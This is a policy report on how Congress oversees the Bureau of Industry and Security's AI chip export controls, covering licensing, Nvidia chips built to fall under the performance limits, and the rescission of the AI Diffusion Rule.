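# Congressional Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security and AI Chip Export Controls

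## How AI chip export controls work and what powers Congress holds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. Since 2022 those controls have covered the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in which Congress gave the executive branch broad power over exports and kept certain rights to information for itself. BIS implements that law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2025 members of Congress from both parties have questioned the bureau's staffing, licensing and enforcement of AI chip controls, and how much of that work Congress gets to see.

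### Why the United States controls AI chips

AI developers need specialized processors both for training, when a model learns from very large amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers users (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machinery that chip factories need. Chinese chipmakers lag in design, but their larger problem is volume. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited an estimate in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

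The case for controls is that if this shortage of computing power holds back China's AI companies and military, the United States should not relieve it. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, argued instead that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which earn revenue and preserve leverage, than for Huawei to take over a market that American firms have had to leave.

Both sides of the debate over chip controls can cite ECRA's policy statement, in the U.S. Code (2018). It lists preserving US military superiority among the purposes of export controls. It also permits controls only after full consideration of their economic impact, and states that unilateral controls on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective.

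Three Nvidia products recur in the dispute. The least powerful is the H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market. The H200 is more powerful, and BIS has accepted license applications for it on easier terms since January 2026. Blackwell is the most powerful, and Chinese buyers are not allowed to have it.

### One export, step by step

A supplier that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company starts by finding the chip's number on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. An exporter unsure of the number can ask BIS, which gives itself 14 days to answer under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR that governs licensing.

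A license is BIS's permission for a particular controlled export. Whether the sale needs one depends on the destination, the buyer and the use, as well as the number. A chip in this class needs a license for China. Other goods may need one because of the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies and bodies that may not receive specified US goods without a license. The EAR also apply outside the United States, covering foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of US content.

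Since November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have also needed licenses, with some exceptions, to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. They also need a license to send them to any data center worldwide that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. This last requirement targets remote access, the use of a chip over a network while the chip stays in another country.

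The supplier then files its application, for which ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an applicant seeking to export H200s must certify that the customer has sufficient security procedures, that US supply is sufficient, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American users. The applicant must also identify certain remote users of the chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export.

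When reviewing a license application, BIS examines the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. It applies either a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, or case-by-case review, under which they weigh it on its merits. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls this an exception to the earlier policy. The practical difference is large, since some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as an effective ban.

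The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give a legal basis if it recommends denial. If an agency misses the deadline, the rules treat its silence as having no objection. When the agencies disagree, the application climbs a ladder:

| Stage | Who decides | Days to act | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | – |
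| Agency review | Defense, Energy and State recommend | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the agencies | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |

The last appeal goes to the President. The columns total 90 days, the limit the EAR set for resolving an application or sending it to the White House. But the clock stops while an applicant supplies missing information, while officials check a foreign buyer, and while the US government waits for another government's assurances. ECRA also expresses Congress's view that BIS should generally finish within 30 days, but there is no consequence for missing that target. The average processing time was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export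 licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026).

Almost none of this is visible to outsiders. A former Operating Committee chair, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explained that a company learns the decision in its dispute but not the concerns each agency raised. Some in Congress also distrust the process itself. A December 2023 review by Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reported claims that BIS officials routinely ignored other agencies' recommendations. The ladder also settles only disputes over filed applications. Mondaq's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Releases Report On 90-Day Review Of BIS* summarizes another complaint from the review, that if BIS decides alone that an item needs no license, the other agencies may never get to comment.

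If BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant within five days of deciding and give its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. A license covers only the items, parties and uses named in it, and usually carries conditions. BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application voids it from the day of issue.

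After shipment, the concern is diversion, in which a lawfully exported chip reaches a buyer or country that may not have it. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets Commerce inspect goods after delivery, issue subpoenas, seize shipments, run undercover operations and make arrests. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For civil cases, the 2018 text set a maximum of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a large chip sale depends on the sale's value.

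### How Congress lent out its power

The Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Since 1949, Congress has delegated much of that power through four comprehensive dual-use statutes for the practical reason, according to Khawam, that the executive is better placed to make detailed and time-sensitive decisions. Congress passed ECRA as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the annual defense policy law, and members often use it to carry other bills.

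ECRA instructs the President to control exports and directs the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy, to keep the lists and issue the licenses. Congress set a few specific rules itself. Commerce must refuse a license for activity that would contribute materially to nuclear explosives, missiles or chemical and biological weapons. It must also give three committees 30 days' notice before licensing militarily significant goods to a state sponsor of terrorism. But ECRA names no AI chip and sets no performance limit, so the executive branch makes the decisions on TPP, the H200 and which countries need a license.

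BIS can make export control decisions quickly mainly because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts nearly everything it does under ECRA from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Unlike most agencies, BIS generally does not have to publish a proposed rule, take public comment, or defend the result in court if someone sues. The exceptions are narrow. Civil penalties require a formal hearing, and the separate process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" must include public comment.

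The exemption is older than ECRA. ACUS, the federal conference that studies agency procedure, described licensing decisions under the earlier export law as final and unreviewable. That law's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section in the U.S. Code recorded Congress's wish for public comment on new controls where practicable, but ECRA's procedure section has no equivalent sentence.

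The Congressional Research Service thinks courts could still rule on whether a particular BIS action complies with the statute or the Constitution. Finding someone entitled to sue is harder, and the companies most affected have little reason to try, because a chipmaker that won a case against the terms of its license could lose the license.

BIS uses the exemption mostly through interim final rules, which take effect at once and invite comment afterward. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips, took effect two days before its publication. The remote access rule of November 2026 came out on a Sunday and was in force that Thursday. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Other parts of the executive branch can thus act through BIS to use the exemption from ordinary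 procedure that Congress gave Commerce.

An is-informed letter, a private notice to a company that a specified export now needs a license, is faster still. ECRA authorizes notice to one person "individually" as an alternative to amending the regulations. A letter can stop a shipment without a public rule, and the public may learn of it only if the company or the press reports it. Feith told senators that Commerce had reportedly used such letters against a Chinese chip plant, and said they were no substitute for public listings.

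These shortcuts all speed up rulemaking, but they don't shorten the time exporters wait for an official to read their applications.

### The committees and their tools

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (Senate Banking) are mainly responsible for overseeing BIS. Under ECRA, they receive advance notice of changes to the EAR. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees set the bureau's funding. The House Select Committee on China investigates and publicizes issues but cannot send bills to the floor. It has pressed BIS on technical gaps, warning in 2026 that ambiguous rules might let manufacturers such as TSMC ship advanced chip dies to unapproved designers outside China.

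Between them, and with the two chambers as a whole, they have these tools:

- Statute: Congress can fix a threshold or ban a sale outright, and no BIS rule can override it, but a presidential veto raises the price to two-thirds of both chambers.
- Appropriations: Congress sets the bureau's budget and can forbid spending on a stated purpose, which bites harder at an agency that may not charge license fees.
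- Confirmation: the Senate can block a nominee to run BIS or extract promises first, though it has little hold on those promises afterward.
- Hearings and subpoenas: a hearing puts officials on the record, while a subpoena usually needs the majority's support and can take a long court fight to enforce.
- ECRA's information rights and annual report: these open files that the public cannot see, but the law sets no penalty for a late answer.
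- Reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's auditor, and by Commerce's inspector general: both can examine records and publish what they find, and neither can compel BIS to follow the advice.
- The Congressional Review Act: both chambers can void a new rule by simple majority, subject again to veto.

ECRA keeps license applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary finds their release to be in the national interest. But Commerce must give this information to a committee of jurisdiction at the request of its chairman or its ranking minority member, the senior member from the party out of power. The U.S. Congress added this right to the older export law in 1981. The minority can therefore request files without winning a vote, which it can seldom do with a subpoena. A follow-up letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) notes that Senator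 Elizabeth Warren, the committee's ranking member, invoked the right over chip enforcement in July 2026.

A member who obtains confidential information may not disclose it unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made that determination in November 2026, when it released records of chip licenses for China, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

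BIS's annual report is due by December 31 and must cover processing times, enforcement and the effects of controls on US technological leadership. According to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, BIS had not yet published its reports for 2024 and 2025 in spring 2026.

Congress added a second report in August 2025 through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). Each year BIS must now give the two main committees an itemized list of license applications to supply companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries that are on the Entity List or the military end-user list. The list gives the buyer, the item, the estimated value and the decision, along with the results of end-use checks. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*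 points out that the committees could already have asked for all of this. Now they no longer have to know what to ask for. The report does not cover sales to Chinese buyers on neither list, however many chips they order.

GAO can only persuade agencies to act. In *Export Controls* (2025), it faulted BIS for not assessing its long-term staffing needs and for sharing information poorly with the departments that review licenses. Commerce agreed with the recommendations, though this committed it to little.

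GAO also has a part in the Congressional Review Act, under which its opinions can start a legal process. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures for a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers must pass and the President can veto. ECRA's exemption does not cover this law, which is in a different chapter of the same title of the Code. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) applied the Act even to a press release, in which BIS had announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

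If an agency never submits a rule, Congress treats the printing of a GAO opinion in the Congressional Record as a substitute, and it enacted its first disapproval by that route in 2018 (Brannon and Carey, *The Congressional Review Act*, 2024). Warren had the opinion on the BIS press release printed six days after GAO issued it (Congressional Record, *Senate Floor*, 2026).

A successful resolution also bars the agency from issuing a rule in "substantially the same form," according to the law firm Pillsbury. So if Congress struck down a rule that loosened chip controls, BIS could not loosen them again in much the same way.

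However, the act excludes rules of "particular applicability," which GAO understands as rules addressed to an identified party and its specific circumstances. The act therefore almost certainly doesn't cover an individual license, and it probably doesn't cover an is-informed letter to one company, though these are two of the quickest and least visible actions BIS takes.

### Speed and scrutiny

ECRA calls for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also flexible enough to meet new threats. With AI chips, these aims conflict. Chipmakers release new products every year or so, but a performance limit written into statute stays the same until Congress changes it. Proposing a control publicly gives buyers time to stock up before it takes effect. Prior review of individual licenses would add weeks to a process that exporters already find slow. In the US-China Business Council's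 survey, only 30 percent of companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Because BIS need not publish its proposals, it may miss loopholes that outside readers would have caught. McCaul's review charged BIS with too often putting business ahead of national security, while the exporters in the survey complain of the reverse. Because the files are closed, outsiders cannot easily test either charge or tell whether a license reflects a security judgment or lobbying.

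Some kinds of oversight slow the bureau more than others. A notice period before BIS issues a license delays the sale. A request for files or a yearly report comes afterward and doesn't directly delay anything, but compiling it may take time from the officials who review license applications. Congress seems to have recognized this problem, since its 2025 reporting law requires BIS to produce the new list "subject to the availability of appropriations."

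## Chips designed to fall below the limits, 2022 to 2025

BIS began work on its first limits on AI chips in spring 2022, according to GAO's December 2024 review, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. It released them as an interim final rule on October 7, 2022. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that the limits did not cover. BIS took a year to revise the rule, and Nvidia then built the H20 to fit under the revised limits. Chinese firms bought H20s without a license until April 2025.

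### The first limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China as an advanced AI chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

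The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length gives a chip roughly the same score for both. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800 in each case.

The condition on chip-to-chip speed made technical sense. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, and when the links are slow, fast processors sit idle. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing the links and leaving the processor unchanged.

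Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the controls only just covered it. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a new chip for China. This account comes from government sources interviewed for *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

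The officials missed a routine feature of chip manufacturing. Some defects are unavoidable, so Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips, along with tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after production to switch off a faulty section. It blew fuses on A100s to cut their link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left their processing power untouched, and sold them as the A800. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, but a customer cannot repair a blown fuse. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, required minor re-engineering and appeared in March 2023.

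Slower links between chips turned out to be a modest handicap. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Developers could also write software that sent less traffic between chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, did a good deal of this. The industry analyst Ben Thompson took its methods as evidence that it had used H800s, because many of those methods make most sense on chips with slow links.

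### The 2023 revision and total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its revision on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that some chips outside the first limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability." It dropped the condition on chip-to-chip speed, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center, pointed out. BIS told one commenter in the 2023 document that it was keeping this condition, but the new control text does not contain it.

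BIS also replaced the old score with TPP. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed definition, so engineers could calculate different scores for the same chip. TPP counts only multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model takes this form.

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

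The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. TPP is therefore comparable with the old score, and BIS kept 4,800 as its main limit.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The 2022 rule already required exporters to use the figure without sparsity, which is about 989 trillion. Halving this gives about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the chip's processing power under the rule is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 had the same processing power, so it also needed a license once BIS stopped considering link speed.

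Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 74 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 74 × 16, or 2,368. The H100's TPP is about 6.7 times as high, the same ratio that appears in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).

A limit on TPP alone would have left buyers free to combine many small chips into an equally powerful system. To prevent this, BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The revised rule had two tiers:

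- Upper tier: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- Lower tier: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For lower-tier chips, an exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it could ship without a license. BIS told GAO that it had received 66 such notifications in roughly the program's first year. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centers from both tiers if their TPP was below 4,800.

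The H20 belonged to neither tier. Its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 limit. Its area was about 814 square millimeters, which gave it a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The margins were so small that Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to stay under both limits.

### Why the H20 was still useful

TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a lot for inference. A language model generates its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. The arithmetic for each piece takes little time, so the processor often waits for data.

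The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, 19 percent faster than the H100's 3.35. This fits the claim in the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The institute, a think tank, was campaigning to stop H20 sales. The H100 is far faster at work dominated by arithmetic, such as most training or reading a very long prompt.

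| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | November 2022 to October 2023, about 11 months |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Never |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | March to October 2023, nearly 7 months |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Early 2024 to April 2025, about 14 months |

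When BIS wrote its first two rules, inference played a small part in building advanced models. By late 2024, developers were using it to generate training data and to let models learn from their own attempts at a problem, and the newest models could use large amounts of computing to reason before answering.

BIS had already restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, in December 2024. The restriction did not cover memory packaged with a processor, so Chinese companies could still buy it inside an H20. News of the plan had come out in July, and RAND believes that Chinese firms stockpiled the memory in the five months before the restriction.

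By spring 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could stop these orders without a new rule, because the EAR already barred the use of such chips in Chinese supercomputers. By its estimate, the buyers would have had to spread the chips across about 500 data centers to keep each cluster too small to count as a supercomputer.

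On April 9, 2025, the government privately notified Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia disclosed this the following week. The notice also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which counted under the published limits. In July, Khawam recounts, the administration said it would allow the sales, which the license requirement had held up for about three months. Six months later, BIS eased its terms for the H200 as well.

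### What the 2022–23 gap cost

Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. This figure is the best public indication of how many A800s and H800s Chinese firms bought, but it overstates the amount because it includes chips that few people use for AI.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of what the chips could do. It reported training its V3 model on H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, put this at roughly 2,000 chips running for three months, and judged the model to be about eight months behind the best American ones. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

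Helen Toner of CSET told a House Judiciary subcommittee on May 7, 2025, that DeepSeek had trained its system with "a large number of chips that they imported in the gap" between the two rules. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, she took this as evidence in favor of export controls, saying that DeepSeek could no longer buy such chips after October 2023 and that its chief executive had named access to computing power as his biggest limitation. Another witness, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, called the controls "utterly" futile so far because China kept finding ways around them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*.

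It is hard to say how much difference an earlier fix would have made to DeepSeek. RAND believes the company would have had to train V3 on H20s, which have far less computing power per chip. But its parent company had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any limits existed. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, said it also had at least 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy.

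An earlier ban would also have sent some buyers to smugglers sooner. While the H800 was legal, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, because the legal chips were nearly as good. Allen testified to a House science subcommittee, in *DeepSeek*, that H100 smuggling was under way on a large scale by early 2024. Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to get in bulk, so the year-long gap probably saved Chinese developers money and time, though nobody has shown that DeepSeek would have failed without it.

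### Compliance with a published limit

The industry replies that selling a chip below a published limit is compliance. Companies need to know which sales they may make, and a numerical limit makes that clear. If Nvidia had refused permitted sales because it guessed officials might disapprove, a competitor could have made them instead. BIS has mostly accepted this argument. Its officials told GAO that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits and that industry was generally complying. BIS wrote in its 2023 rule that company compliance programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written," and gave this as its reason for needing better rules.

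The industry is right that the A800 and H800 were legal to sell. The H20's legality is less clear, because exporters must also consider what a buyer will do with a chip. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that sees signs of a prohibited use must ask questions. The Institute for Progress argued that orders large enough for hundreds of supercomputers were such a sign, and that Tencent had probably already built a supercomputer with H20s. The claim about Tencent was an inference from the company's published account of its AI training, and a seller might reasonably have asked for firmer evidence.

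Chipmakers also doubted that the limits were worth their cost. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Commerce for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the controls were protecting national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025).

Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, had already asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the 2022 rule and its 2023 revision, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO's review describes how BIS wrote the rules and how companies complied, but GAO did not assess whether the rules achieved their objectives. The review sorts companies' complaints into ten categories, including unclear wording, the cost of lawyers, and the lack of time to prepare.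 Some companies wanted BIS to go back to proposing rules before enforcing them, but BIS objected that buyers would stock up during the delay.

### More engineers or more pressure

More chip engineers at BIS might well have prevented the original mistake. Nearly all advanced chipmakers design chips to tolerate defects, so an experienced designer could have told BIS that Nvidia might slow its links without designing a new chip. BIS did seek technical advice from the Energy Department and from an advisory committee of industry and government representatives. But the people who knew Nvidia's products best worked for Nvidia, which had little reason to suggest a tighter limit. RAND urged BIS to hire its own chip hardware specialists. Fist wanted a technical team to help define control parameters, and suggested putting it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can hire more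 flexibly and pay more than much of the government.

The delay in correcting the mistake is harder to blame on a lack of engineers. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022 (RAND says November), but the revision came in October 2023. BIS reported that in the intervening months it reviewed 43 sets of public comments, worked with its advisory committee on new limits, and held discussions with allies. Seven departments, including Commerce, also had to review the rules. More engineers could have sped up the design of the new limits, but not the discussions with allies or the reviews by other departments.

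BIS could also have acted faster by sending Nvidia an is-informed letter to stop H800 sales while it worked on the rule, much as the government did with the H20 in 2025. A letter would have exposed the government to complaints about secrecy and unequal treatment, since a rival with a similar chip might not have received one. Sales continued for most of a year after officials saw the problem, partly because BIS chose not to send a letter.

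The H20 followed the same pattern. According to the Institute for Progress, researchers and engineers in the AI industry could see that inference chips were important almost a year before the government acted, and a rule covering the H20 was reportedly ready. Gregory Allen complained in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* that Chinese customers and their suppliers look for loopholes continuously, while the government updates its controls only once a year.

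Congress was poorly placed to press for a quicker fix in 2023. The A800 and H800 needed no license, so exporters filed no applications for them, and the committees' right to see license files was of little use. Members could still have asked about Nvidia's published China revenue or called officials to explain why the new chips were legal. At least some of the pressure was for looser controls. In a comment on the 2022 rule, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that it was too broad and would damage American industry.

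The hearings on DeepSeek in April and May 2025 took place about a year and a half after BIS had restricted the H800. The first was on April 8, only a day before the government notified Nvidia about the H20, so it probably did not prompt that notice. At that hearing, Allen criticized Congress for giving BIS "grossly inadequate resources." At a House Foreign Affairs hearing that November, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, urged members to help the bureau hire more subject experts, according to Medill on the Hill.

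Congressional pressure could have had more effect in July 2025. By then the government understood what the H20 could do and had restricted it once. The administration let sales resume because it had changed its mind about whether China should have the chips, and it did not need a vote in Congress to do so. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, includes a ban on new chips that fall just under its highest limits.

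## The AI Diffusion Rule, dropped by press release and replaced 18 months later

Besides buying chips redesigned to fit under the export limits, Chinese companies could try to buy or rent stronger ones outside China, through subsidiaries and data centers in countries where BIS required no license. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control this trade with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, then took another 18 months to replace it. For much of that time, exporters, officials and members of Congress disagreed about which older controls still applied.

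### What the rule did

The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a license to send the strongest AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restriction, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Most other countries had caps on the chips they could receive, which could rise if suppliers met strict security and reporting standards. An exporter could also send one customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished AI model, for the most advanced models whose weights are not public.

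Chipmakers disliked almost all of the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) called the approach "poorly calibrated" and complained that the country quotas covered mainstream products regardless of the buyer's intended use. The association filed the comments in April 2025, three months after the rule took effect and a month before exporters had to comply with most of it.

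### The May 2025 press release

On May 13, 2025, two days before that deadline, Commerce dropped the rule in a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement, but gave no date and few details.

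The department published the release in two versions. The web page said it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said it had "initiated" one. The difference matters because an agency repeals a rule by publishing another, and until it does, the old one stays in the Code of Federal Regulations. When Commerce answered questions from GAO on January 30, 2026, more than eight months later, it had taken none of the steps needed to repeal or replace the rule. Rulemaking procedure probably doesn't explain the delay, because ECRA lets BIS skip public comment. BIS could have repealed the rule with a short interim final rule on the day of the press release.

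### The alleged Blackwell gap

The trouble came from where BIS had put an older limit, one that covered Chinese-owned firms abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. From November 17, 2023, an exporter needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the firm itself was in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS put this limit in section 744.23 of the EAR.
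2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the limit for the strongest chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. If every buyer in Malaysia needed a license, a separate limit on Chinese-owned buyers there was redundant.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. It did not move the older limit back.

An exporter could conclude from this that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a license to buy servers with Blackwell chips. Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Chinese firms had apparently been using this loophole for months, although their head offices in China still could not buy the same chips.

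On that reading, a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia would have needed a license for weaker chips but none for a Blackwell, because BIS had moved the limit only for the strongest chips and left the one for weaker chips in section 744.23. Nobody at BIS can have intended that. Some lawyers saw no gap at the time. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a May 2025 analysis for clients, listed the limit on Chinese-owned companies worldwide among the controls that BIS had announced no plans to change. But according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the announcement left the trade uncertain whether BIS had suspended the older controls too.

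BIS took a year to settle whether the 2023 limit was still in force. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. BIS published its guidance on Sunday, May 31, writing that it had recently received questions about whether the limit still applied and that "the answer is yes." The limit predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

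According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), administration officials argued for a week over whether their own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to send Nvidia Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. In public, BIS maintained that it had enforced the limit continuously since November 2023.

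BIS has the stronger legal argument. Section 742.6 required a license for these sales throughout, and a limit dating from 2023 was not one of the Diffusion Rule's "new" requirements. But exporters also need to know what the government will enforce, and the bureau's position is weaker on that point. Less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO had described the May 2025 policy as categorical non-enforcement that suspended the rule's licensing requirements, and had mentioned no exception for Chinese-owned firms. A server distributor in Singapore might have read the policy the same way.

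Nobody has published a count of the chips that went through the gap, but the guidance suggests there were some. BIS told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice," which it would have had little reason to do if no one had bought any.

Congress could not have found these sales in the license files, because sellers who think they don't need a license don't apply for one. One outward sign was that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, although legal purchases by non-Chinese firms and smuggling both contributed to that. If a committee had asked Kessler in mid-2025 which license requirements survived the press release, it would probably have got the May 2026 answer a year earlier. BIS did not need more staff to write the guidance, which is about a page long.

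### The foundry dispute

The same press release created uncertainty about a control on AI chip manufacturing. Foundries, led by TSMC, make chips to other companies' designs. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) from TSMC for its Ascend AI processors. BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it published on January 16, 2025, a day after the Diffusion Rule.

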